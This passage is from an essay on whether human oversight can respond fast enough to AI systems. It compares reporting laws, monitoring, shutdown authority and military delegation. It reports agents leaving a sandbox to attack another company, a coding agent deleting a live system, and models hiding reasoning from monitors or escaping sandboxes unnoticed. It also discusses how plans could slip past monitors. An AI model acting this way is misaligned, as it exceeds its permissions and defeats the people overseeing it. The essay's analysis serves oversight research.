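Anthropic has compared its arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things these evaluators lack: funding that the bank can't withdraw, agreed steps for escalating a concern, and the power to act at the end of those steps. They propose a supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, who could block it from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

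Companies make the first two decisions over weeks or months, so a supervisor would have time to object. The third, a power to refuse permission, works only if someone asks for permission, and the OpenAI agents left their sandbox without it. In that situation the supervisor would need the right to halt a run already under way. The proposed escalation, from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body, would also be too slow for events that unfold in an afternoon, as they did on 19 July, even with a time limit on each step.

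Regulators may also leave their formal powers unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The US federal government has no general power to block a dangerous model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would create one. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Approval before release suits risks that begin with release, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model.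 Government evaluators inside OpenAI might at least have seen the warnings.

### Exercises and emergency plans

Officials could make up for slow procedures by practising. RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as senior US national security officials while cyberattacks disrupt the country. At first they don't know whether the attacker is a foreign state or an AI acting on its own. This delays their decision, because sanctions or retaliation only make sense against a government, and hitting the wrong target could start a war.

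Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*. Players in these exercises take roles such as the US president, the head of the leading AI company and the AI systems.

Games like these can reveal, before an emergency, that nobody in the room knows who may order a data centre to shut down. They are much less useful for measuring how fast a government would respond. As in Millennium Challenge, the result depends on the organisers' assumptions, here about how quickly the imaginary AI moves. The players also start out free, together and aware that something is about to go wrong, and in a real emergency getting to that point could take longer than everything the game includes.

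Written plans are at an early stage too. Gruetzemacher's list of last-resort measures, for example, gives no official the authority to use them. *Signals in the Noise* concludes that existing approaches to governing AI weren't designed for loss of control. Rules based on known risks depend on people being able to foresee the harm, and learning from deployed systems depends on their being able to undo it.

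SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and for managing the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. The duty to follow the plan could matter more than the reporting deadline. If OpenAI put its new 30-minute pause rule into its plan, ignoring the rule would break the law. The state would still act months later, but OpenAI's staff would know in advance that they had to pause. However, developers write these plans themselves, so they can make compliance easy by promising nothing specific.

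### How fast intruders move

Security companies report attacks that take much less time than any of these procedures. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi quote two figures from 2026. CrowdStrike recorded an intruder spreading from one machine to another in 27 seconds. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, recorded a handoff in 22 seconds, meaning one group of criminals broke in and passed the access to another. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that a person who has to notice, evaluate and escalate an alert can't intervene in 27 seconds. They are clearly right, and New York's 72 hours is 9,600 times as long.

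The 27-second figure was the fastest case in CrowdStrike's report, but the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes. Mandiant's figure measures how quickly one criminal group hands access to another, and the second group may not have done any damage by the time of the handoff. Both companies sell protection against fast attacks, and their figures cover only the intrusions they saw.

The average time an intruder takes to reach a second machine is more worrying than the record, because it describes an ordinary case. OpenAI's rule gives responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and an average intruder reaches a second machine before then. Even so, a pause after half an hour would have prevented most of the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the OpenAI agents needed about 13 hours to gain administrator-level access.

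Some fast actions can be reversed. *Signals in the Noise* describes a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided the best solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Reviewing the deletion afterwards could not have prevented it, but people did restore the service.

### Time to build and time to check

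AI companies can also outpace their overseers over months by producing new models faster than anyone can examine them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish two numbers for each new generation of model. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents were set in advance.

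Suppose a laboratory produces a new model generation every four months, and its only review team takes six months to review each one. The first generation is ready in month 4, and its review ends in month 10. The second is ready in month 8, but its review can't start until month 10, so it ends in month 16. The third is ready in month 12, and its review ends in month 22. The time from a model being ready to the end of its review therefore grows from six months to eight and then ten.

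A second team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next generation was ready. The reviewers would always be describing a model the laboratory had already replaced, unless reviews became quicker or the laboratory developed new models more slowly.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat checking that takes longer than building as a warning sign of *review debt*, which builds up when a company starts on the next generation before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last one. They don't claim that control is lost at that point, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. They also propose that each laboratory publish a rule stating what it must finish before the next important step, and that a breach of the rule trigger a pause.

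A laboratory could make its numbers look better by starting the first clock late or narrowing the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks. Until one exists, the laboratory would keep them itself and publish its definitions. Publishing doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, so this arrangement would be easy to start but might change very little.

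The two numbers that Rosenbacke and colleagues want published would provide no information about an emergency that lasts an afternoon. In that case, the time from an important warning to an adequate assessment of it would be more useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this interval is worth recording, but they don't ask for it to be published.

### When days are fast enough

The dates of the OpenAI incident show how much time the legal deadlines could leave to act if they covered such cases. If OpenAI had treated the unauthorised internet access of 26 May as a reportable incident that day, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 10 June, the day before OpenAI began training the highly persistent model. If the reporting period had started with the second warning, on 27 June, California's deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after agents ran their first command at Hugging Face.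 New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, leaving 11 days to act before that command.

A deadline of a few days can therefore help when the warning comes weeks before the harm. Even then, the state office would have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop, because it couldn't order a halt. On 19 July the agents read stored secrets less than three hours after the alert, so a report due within 24 hours would have come too late.

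Punishment doesn't need to be fast. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times, 118 days after the company disclosed its role. The delay gave the state time to collect evidence, and a lawsuit can still make other companies more careful. Learning from incidents can also be slow, as long as the same failure doesn't recur in the meantime. California will publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028.

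Oversight may be too slow even for risks that develop over months. Large developers have to send California a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI every three months by default. If AI research effort doubles every 79 days, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate implies, it would more than double between one summary and the next. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and at that rate research effort would grow about 125-fold in the meantime. The estimated growth rate may be far too high, but a law written for today's laboratories could be out of date before it takes effect.

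No current reporting deadline helps people who are under attack. A report under SB 53 goes to a state office, but the company that most needs the warning may be the victim. KQED reports that Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion on its own. Outside observers couldn't have reliably warned it either. *Signals in the Noise* finds that public information alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time, because the most useful evidence is in private records. Much of that evidence belongs to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, which generally aren't the organisations watching for this kind of danger.

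## What slows an AI down, and whether overseers can speed up with AI

A reporting deadline of several days is short enough if an AI needs weeks to do anything decisive. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than people doesn't necessarily get 50 times as much done, and its overseers can use fast AI too.

### Thinking fast and acting fast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative effects on society "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' commentary on their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. A language model is an invention and a code editor that uses one is a product, but people still have to adopt the editor and change how they work.

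If this is right, people won't quickly put an AI in charge of courts or power grids, because they take years to install and trust new systems. But an AI can also do harm through computers it can already reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't need anyone to adopt a new product.

Purely digital work can go very fast. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that AI agents had settled whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person nearly four working years.

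OpenAI's researchers did some of the work during those 88 hours. They moved agents from other problems after a smaller group solved a related one, switched them to a newer version of the model, and passed useful ideas between groups. OpenAI thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that data from two outside mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. Even so, the agents did in days what generations of mathematicians had not managed, which is good evidence that AI can be extremely fast at digital work.

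Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof needs no factory, laboratory or permit, and a computer can check it. Writing this proof in a checkable form and verifying it took 17 hours, about a fifth of the time the agents took to find it. Overseers have no comparable way to check whether an agent's actions are safe.

Attacks on software are more relevant to oversight, and they have sped up too. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites a tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software weakness and the first known attack on it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Defenders who take a month to install a fix are now often too late.

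Money limits even digital work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions of dollars", which an AI acting on its own would have to earn or take from someone. But this limit is weakening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $3 million today would cost $3,000 in three years. An agent may also have computing power that its owner has already paid for, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

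Factories, experiments and human consent are harder to speed up than digital work, but the delays they cause help overseers only if the AI has to wait after the first detectable sign of trouble. Suppose an agent's plan needs 50 hours of digital work at human speed and a two-day wait for a supplier to approve an order. If the agent works 50 times faster than people, the digital work takes one hour and the whole plan takes 49. Overseers have about two days to respond if the order looks suspicious, but only one hour if the order looks routine and only the later digital work looks suspicious.

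Physical and social limits therefore weaken premise 1 (that an AI can complete decisive steps before overseers can respond) mainly for plans whose slow steps are easy to notice.

### One successful shutdown

An AI trying to escape oversight may have to avoid detection at every step, because being caught once may be enough to stop it. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each suspicious step, the AI gets through 20 steps unnoticed about 12% of the time, and through 50 steps about 0.5% of the time. A long plan can therefore fail even against a poor monitor. Working faster doesn't reduce the number of steps, but it can let the AI finish before anyone acts on an alert.

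This is a strong objection to premise 3, which claims that overseers can't use their superior resources before the window closes. But the calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated. If the monitor has a blind spot, an AI that gets past it once can probably do so again, so a plan with 50 steps may be hardly more likely to be caught than a plan with one.

Running many copies of an AI can make an unlikely escape likely. If 100 agents each have a 5% chance of escaping unnoticed, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Overseers do much better if they respond to the first alert by stopping all 100 agents instead of only the one that caused it, because most of the others may not have tried yet.

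Divided authority can also require overseers to succeed several times. Suppose copies of an AI are running at three companies, and each company independently has an 80% chance of shutting its copies down in time. All three succeed only about half the time, and one failure may be enough for the AI to survive.

Even a single overseer with full authority might hesitate to shut down a system that too many people depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts AI slowly is reassuring here, because dependence would then grow slowly too. AI companies may be the exception. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. If a company that relies on its models this way shut them down, much of its own research would halt while its competitors continued.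 The people best able to stop a dangerous model could therefore be among the first to become too dependent on it to do so.

People also tend to restart what they have stopped. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. It then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

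This was a reasonable decision, because the tests are useful. But the AI gets another chance if people reverse a shutdown, so the shutdown's value depends on what they change before then. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after the July server failure without having dealt with the agents' behaviour, and agents were back online within about a day.

### When the agents are badly coordinated

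The need to coordinate could also slow down a large group of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. Each team had one manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average to $1,445. The experiment measured how far the agents would sacrifice safety to save money.

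The gap between teams and single agents varied widely by model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at working in teams.

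Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared duty to the others. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it harmed patients, or try to fix it if they noticed. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged across models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
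|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. Combining a safety lead with a safety document worked most reliably across the two programming tasks. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results of the news task less well. All the models came from Anthropic.

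The members of these teams did their assigned jobs but neglected a shared one that nobody had been given. The agents at OpenAI, for example, crashed the server they all depended on. The teams weren't slow, and their members weren't working against each other. This kind of neglect makes accidents more likely, so it could add to the overseers' workload. But it might help overseers catch a group of agents trying to avoid notice, because staying hidden is also a shared duty that each agent could leave to the rest.

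But overseers can't rely on such mistakes. A group of agents could appoint its own lead, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams exploited software weaknesses substantially more often than single agents did. The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes group also worked together well enough to find a proof, though with help from people. Diffusion of responsibility could also affect overseers who use several AI monitors, since each monitor might leave an odd signal for another to report.

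### Using AI to watch AI

Another AI can read eight messages a second, which a person can't. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced AI monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. When the monitor detects a problem, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or flag it for a person to review, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. This kind of monitoring could cut detection time from days to seconds. AI can also speed up the investigation that follows, as it did when Hugging Face analysed the attack on its systems.

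A fast monitor is useful only if it can recognise misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Their evidence comes from AISI's pre-release tests of models.

One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study. Recent models are also better at leaving specific things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens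 of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes under a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show how often the public version would escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, which supports the idea that long plans are easier to catch.

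Models may continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) reports that better initial training helps models reason without writing anything down, and that later training can give them more control over what they do write. The study concludes from these two imperfect measures that monitoring will become harder as models improve.

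Anthropic is trying to monitor what happens inside the model. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has become more urgent because models may be doing more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

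AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. But overseers who rely on it could miss more problems while responding faster to the ones they see.

The time a person takes to decide also limits the benefit of faster detection. The Cipher Brief points out that if a person has to decide, the whole cycle runs at human speed however quickly AI does the other steps. Suppose AI cuts detecting and understanding to one minute in total, and a person then takes 30 minutes to decide. An agent working 50 times faster than people could do about 25 hours of human work during that half hour, unless it has to wait for the answer.

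A human overseer may not understand what they are deciding, even with enough time. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government computer systems, and hired less skilled people in the United States as "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand those changes and approved them anyway. Someone who reads an AI monitor's summary of another AI's work could easily end up in the same position. An article in The Cipher Brief recommends either slowing or narrowing the AI's work until people can review it, or admitting that the decision is automatic and designing the controls accordingly.

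### When an automatic response goes wrong

Overseers could avoid waiting for a person by letting AI respond by itself. The software engineer Boris Tane proposes that AI agents should respond first to faults in computer systems and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but fears an incident in which the agents don't recognise that they are stuck and their repairs make the fault worse. People would then arrive late and have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents had done, and they might even have to counteract agents that were still attempting repairs.

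This is a prediction, though Hochstein cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to which the unexpected behaviour of automated controls contributed. If the prediction is right, automation would save time on ordinary problems but slow the response to the rare ones it can't handle, which could include the first serious incident with a new kind of AI.

Two automated systems can also make each other's mistakes worse. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) includes a war game about a crisis between states with autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended, though a game can't show how likely this is. In civilian oversight, two companies' automated defences might each mistake the other's investigation for an attack and cut off contact. If this had happened in July, OpenAI and Hugging Face might have taken even longer to combine their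 evidence.

The harm from such mistakes depends on what the automatic response does. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 harmless actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, so it raises ten false alarms a day. The company loses little if each alarm pauses one agent for a few minutes. But if each alarm disconnects a hospital's computers, the staff will probably switch the monitor off within a day, and then it won't catch a real attack.

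## Delegated authority in organisations that kept working at high tempo

In many of the failures described so far, someone close to events saw the problem but had to wait for permission to act. Automation can remove that wait. So can *delegated authority*, which gives people close to events advance permission to act. The danger is that they will stop coordinating with each other.

### How mission command works

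Mission command is the military version of delegated authority. German tank commanders used an early form of it when they broke out from Sedan in 1940. Mission command has four parts, and an example from Encyclopedia Geopolitica (2022) illustrates the first three.

1. *Intent.* The commander says what to achieve and why: take Hill 123, so that we can fire from it in support of the assault on Town A.
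2. *Limits.* The unit must stay within certain squares on the map, which keeps it out of its neighbours' way.
3. *Freedom of method.* If Hill 123 turns out to be heavily fortified, the officer on the spot can choose another hill that serves the same purpose.
4. *Training.* People practise together until they can predict how their colleagues will interpret an order.

If a message takes 10 minutes to pass through each of three levels of command in either direction, and the general at the top needs 20 minutes to decide, an officer who has to ask about the fortified hill waits 80 minutes for an answer. An officer who is allowed to choose another hill can decide in 10 minutes and report the change while moving. Only the decision is faster, since the unit still needs as long to spot the guns and climb the hill.

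Coherence depends on the officer knowing the purpose of the order. If the order were only "take Hill 123", the officer would have to attack the fortifications or stop and ask. Knowing the purpose, the officer can change the plan and still help the troops attacking the town. The limits also make clear when to ask, for example if the only other suitable hill is outside the permitted squares.

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, delegating authority lets junior commanders resolve uncertainty themselves but leaves senior commanders with less control over what happens.

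### Ukraine in February 2022

Ukraine's army began to study mission command after independence in 1991 but embraced it only after Russia started the war in the Donbas in 2014, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s battlefield agility pays off in war with Russia* (2022). Zabrodskyi and colleagues' *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* reports that when Russia launched its full invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian strikes and Ukraine's own last-minute redeployments left many Ukrainian air-defence and other systems working but uncoordinated for the first 24 hours. North of Kyiv, Russian forces outnumbered Ukrainian forces 12 to 1.

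Ukrainian units fought on without instructions because their immediate task was obvious. At Hostomel airport, fewer than 200 conscripts led by finance officers held off elite Russian troops for two hours, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Russia then called off a flight of transport planes carrying up to 4,000 reinforcements, though it isn't clear whether the delay was the reason. *Ukraine's military hands decision-making to the lowest possible level* (Champion, 2022) cites Mykola Bielieskov, an analyst at a Ukrainian government think tank, who said Ukrainians would have been quickly overwhelmed if they had waited for orders from Kyiv.

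Some of the most useful decisions still came from central command. On the second day, a businessman who knew the local terrain proposed blowing up a dam to flood the Irpin river, and General Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commanded the defence of Kyiv, agreed at once. The flood turned a river 10 to 20 metres wide into a lake more than 400 metres wide in places. The decision was quick because the businessman, a stranger, could reach the person in charge.

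Russia's mistakes explain much of the rest. Most of its units received their orders only a day before the invasion, so they lacked fuel and maps and didn't understand how their task fitted into the plan. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think Russian officers were capable of initiative, but their superiors had kept the plan so secret that the officers didn't know what it was meant to achieve. At Mariupol, where Russian commanders understood that the aim was to seize the city, they adapted well. They also attacked along the boundaries between Ukraine's naval, ground and territorial forces, where responsibility was unclear.

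Ukraine's results varied too. The same army lost Kherson and Melitopol with little fighting because it had no major units on the approach from Crimea. Decentralisation probably explains why the defence of Kyiv didn't collapse in the first day or two. Russian errors, the flooded river and Ukraine's artillery better explain why Russia then failed to take the city.

The invasion also showed the problems that arise when limits and training are missing. Ukrainian infantry with portable anti-aircraft missiles often didn't know when their own planes were flying, so they threatened Ukrainian planes as well as Russian ones. Commanders first gave planes and missiles separate times to operate, but keeping the infantry informed was hard, so they switched to separate areas. Territorial units that Ukraine had set up only weeks earlier, with few established chains of command, were in many cases an impediment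 at first.

Ukraine didn't keep all of these habits. Commanders told The Kyiv Independent, in *‘Soviet’ command culture damages war effort*, that as the army expanded several times over, officers began to hide the loss of positions because they feared orders to retake them. Neighbouring units then had no warning that Russian troops were on their flanks. The General Staff denies that it punishes commanders simply for losing ground. Delegation makes honest reporting more important, because senior commanders who no longer approve each action learn about it only from reports.

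### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which operates much of the country's missile force, introduced a doctrine called "mosaic defence" in 2005, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Corps has 31 provincial commands, each with its own intelligence, supplies, missiles and drones. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, each command may act on general instructions issued in advance.

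The doctrine did little for Iran in June 2025. Israel's first strikes killed the chief of the armed forces' general staff and the head of the Guards. They also hit missile commanders who were meeting to discuss retaliation, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Iran's first ballistic missile attack came about 18 hours after the strikes began. The loss of commanders may have caused the delay, but Israel had also destroyed missile launchers, which the institute thought was a likely reason for the weak response. Iran International's *IRGC leadership gaps persist weeks after war with Israel* (2025) reported that key command posts were still empty more than 40 days after the war.

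On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, along with the new head of the Revolutionary Guards and several others. This time the Guards had named successors up to three levels down and delegated tasks beforehand, according to L'Orient-Le Jour. Iran struck four Gulf states within hours and was still firing missiles in April.

The contrast with 2025 suggests that delegation helped, although Iran had also had eight months to prepare in other ways. According to Geopolitical Futures' *Inside Iran's Mosaic Defense*, the speed and reach of the first strikes suggest that local units were working through target lists drawn up in advance, and the central command network seems to have kept sending directions afterwards. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute said in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders knew what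 to do without orders but still needed some means of communication, perhaps field telephones or messengers. Iran therefore survived partly because it had planned ahead and its central command never quite disappeared.

Its coherence is more doubtful. On 1 March, drones hit a port in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister said the attack was "not our choice" and that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). Two days later, a general staff spokesman denied that Iran had attacked Oman, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran denies any attack on Omani soil* (2026). On 7 March, the president apologised to Iran's neighbours and said that forces without commanders had acted on their own initiative.

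Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* doubts the Iranian president's account, because such rapid attacks on several countries look planned. A government that regrets an attack also has an obvious reason to say that nobody ordered it. But if the president was telling the truth, delegation kept Iran fighting and also damaged its relations with a country it needed. The underlying danger, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026), is that leaders who delegate authority and then die can't take it back.

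### Carriers and control rooms

An army's results depend partly on its enemy's mistakes. Organisations that do dangerous work in peacetime avoid that problem. In the 1980s a group of researchers studied several that had unusually few serious accidents and called them high-reliability organisations.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Carriers have a strict hierarchy, but events on deck can move too fast for sailors to consult their superiors. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck therefore has the right and the duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger. Superiors may later criticise the decision, but they don't punish a sailor for stopping operations by mistake.

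*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) found that the same people switch between three ways of working as conditions change. In quiet periods they follow rank and written procedure. When the tempo rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, so a senior officer may defer to an experienced sailor. In an emergency, such as a fire on board, everyone takes up a role they have rehearsed. In air traffic control, colleagues gather around a controller whose screen is filling with aircraft, watch for conflicts and offer advice. The ordinary hierarchy returns as traffic eases.

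These studies count against premise 2, the claim that pressure makes overseers incoherent. Carrier crews and controllers cooperated more closely as the pressure rose. Authority also moved to the people with expertise, whereas threat rigidity predicts that it moves up the hierarchy.

But the researchers chose these organisations for their good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed, so authority might move in the same way in organisations with many accidents. Crews and controllers also practise a familiar task constantly, and they can limit their workload, because a carrier can wave a plane off and controllers can hold flights on the ground. An AI's overseers have that option only if they can slow or suspend the AI.

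Fire crews have less control over what they face. In *The Incident Command System*, Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a large Californian fire department that used this system, which many emergency services use to organise a response. The first officer to arrive takes command, adds roles as more crews appear, and hands over to a more senior officer after a briefing. Bigley and Roberts found that people switched roles as needed and decisions moved to those with the right expertise. Crews could also improvise, as long as they served the overall aim and didn't endanger others. If a plan failed, everyone could pull back and start a new one.

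The system gives strangers a ready-made structure, which the firefighters at Mann Gulch lost when their line broke up. But Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) concluded that it works best when the responders already form a community and the demands are routine for them. An AI incident could involve a developer, a cloud company, a victim and a regulator that have never worked together, facing a problem none of them has seen before.

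### More people who can be wrong

Delegation increases the number of people who can make a serious mistake. If one person has a 1% chance each year of wrongly using some power, giving 50 such people that power raises the yearly chance of misuse to about 40%. Someone who wants to trick the organisation into using that power can also try 50 people.

Two commentators on Boyd disagree about why Germany held back tanks during the 1944 Normandy landings. Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, argues on Slightly East of New that reacting quickly can make a deceived side go wrong faster. German leaders, he says, held back the tanks because they expected the main invasion near Calais. Larry Kummer replies that there is little evidence the deception changed German deployments, and puts more blame on Hitler's command structure. The first reports arrived at about 6 a.m., but Hitler did not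 hear the news or his generals' request to move the tanks until around noon, and he released the tanks that afternoon. If Kummer is right, delegation would have saved the Germans hours, though on Spinney's account deceived local commanders might have used the same freedom to keep the tanks near Calais.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. They must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement often harm the other. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of launching without orders and a 5% chance of failing to launch when ordered. Requiring two officers lowers the chance of an unauthorised launch to 1 in 10,000, but raises the chance of failing to carry out a real order to almost 10%.

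In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him or made him unreachable. This made it harder for the Soviet Union to prevent retaliation by killing the president. But an adviser warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The United States kept a form of this arrangement for years, but in 1962 it also began fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe, so that troops holding a weapon couldn't use it without the code.

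False alarms were a danger too. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, which was probably a bear. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

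Overseers can usually restart an AI they stopped by mistake, whereas a nuclear launch can't be undone. So they can give many people the right to stop the AI and still require several to agree before it starts. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

### An engineer who may halt a run

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is on call at 3 a.m. when a monitor reports that agents in a test may have reached the internet. The company lets her halt any test without asking for approval. Under her instructions, agents in tests must not touch outside systems, and losing a test is better than letting them continue to do so. She needs a colleague's agreement to stop a service that customers depend on, and she can't restart a run or give agents more access.

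She has to know which run caused the alert, whether her stop reaches every copy, and whether colleagues have seen similar behaviour. She also needs to understand the intent. OpenAI's responders had most of the important facts on 27 June and still advised against stopping, so more authority alone might have changed nothing.

If halting the test wastes $40,000 of work and a real escape would cost $10 million, she should halt it whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.4%. This assumes that halting would prevent all of the harm; if it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles. If just one alert in a thousand is real, halting for every alert costs more than it saves. But if the company saves the agents' progress often enough that a pause costs only $2,000, pausing for every alert is worth the money. Reducing the cost of a pause may therefore do as much for oversight as making alerts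 more accurate.

The engineer's own incentives are different, because her colleagues will see the wasted money if she stops a harmless test but may never know if she prevents a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to protect people who object in the way Toyota protects its factory workers, who can pull a cord to stop the whole production line without being punished. Any later review should judge her decision by what she knew at the time, whatever the outcome. The company should also record who overrides a stop and why, or the manager running the test could restart it five minutes later.

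The company can't be sure any of this works until someone has used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want independent observers to watch tests of the power to stop. An unannounced drill could measure how long the engineer takes and whether every copy stops. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean that people are vigilant or that the tests are badly designed.

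An agent trying to avoid a halt would only have to fool the person on call, which is a reason to let several people stop a run. But they could all miss the same problem if they rely on the same AI-written summary. An agent could also cause false alarms until the engineers stopped taking alarms seriously.

Her authority covers only her company's machines, so someone else would have to stop any copies elsewhere. It also doesn't help her wake up and read an alert any faster.

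## Stops fixed in advance and designs that buy time

An engineer with the authority to halt a run still has to wake up, read the alert and decide. A *pre-set stop* needs no new decision because people have already agreed on the condition that triggers it. Other designs still require a decision at the time, but slow the process so that people can keep up. Stock exchanges have tried both on trading programs that act far faster than anyone can think.

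### Five seconds in May 2010

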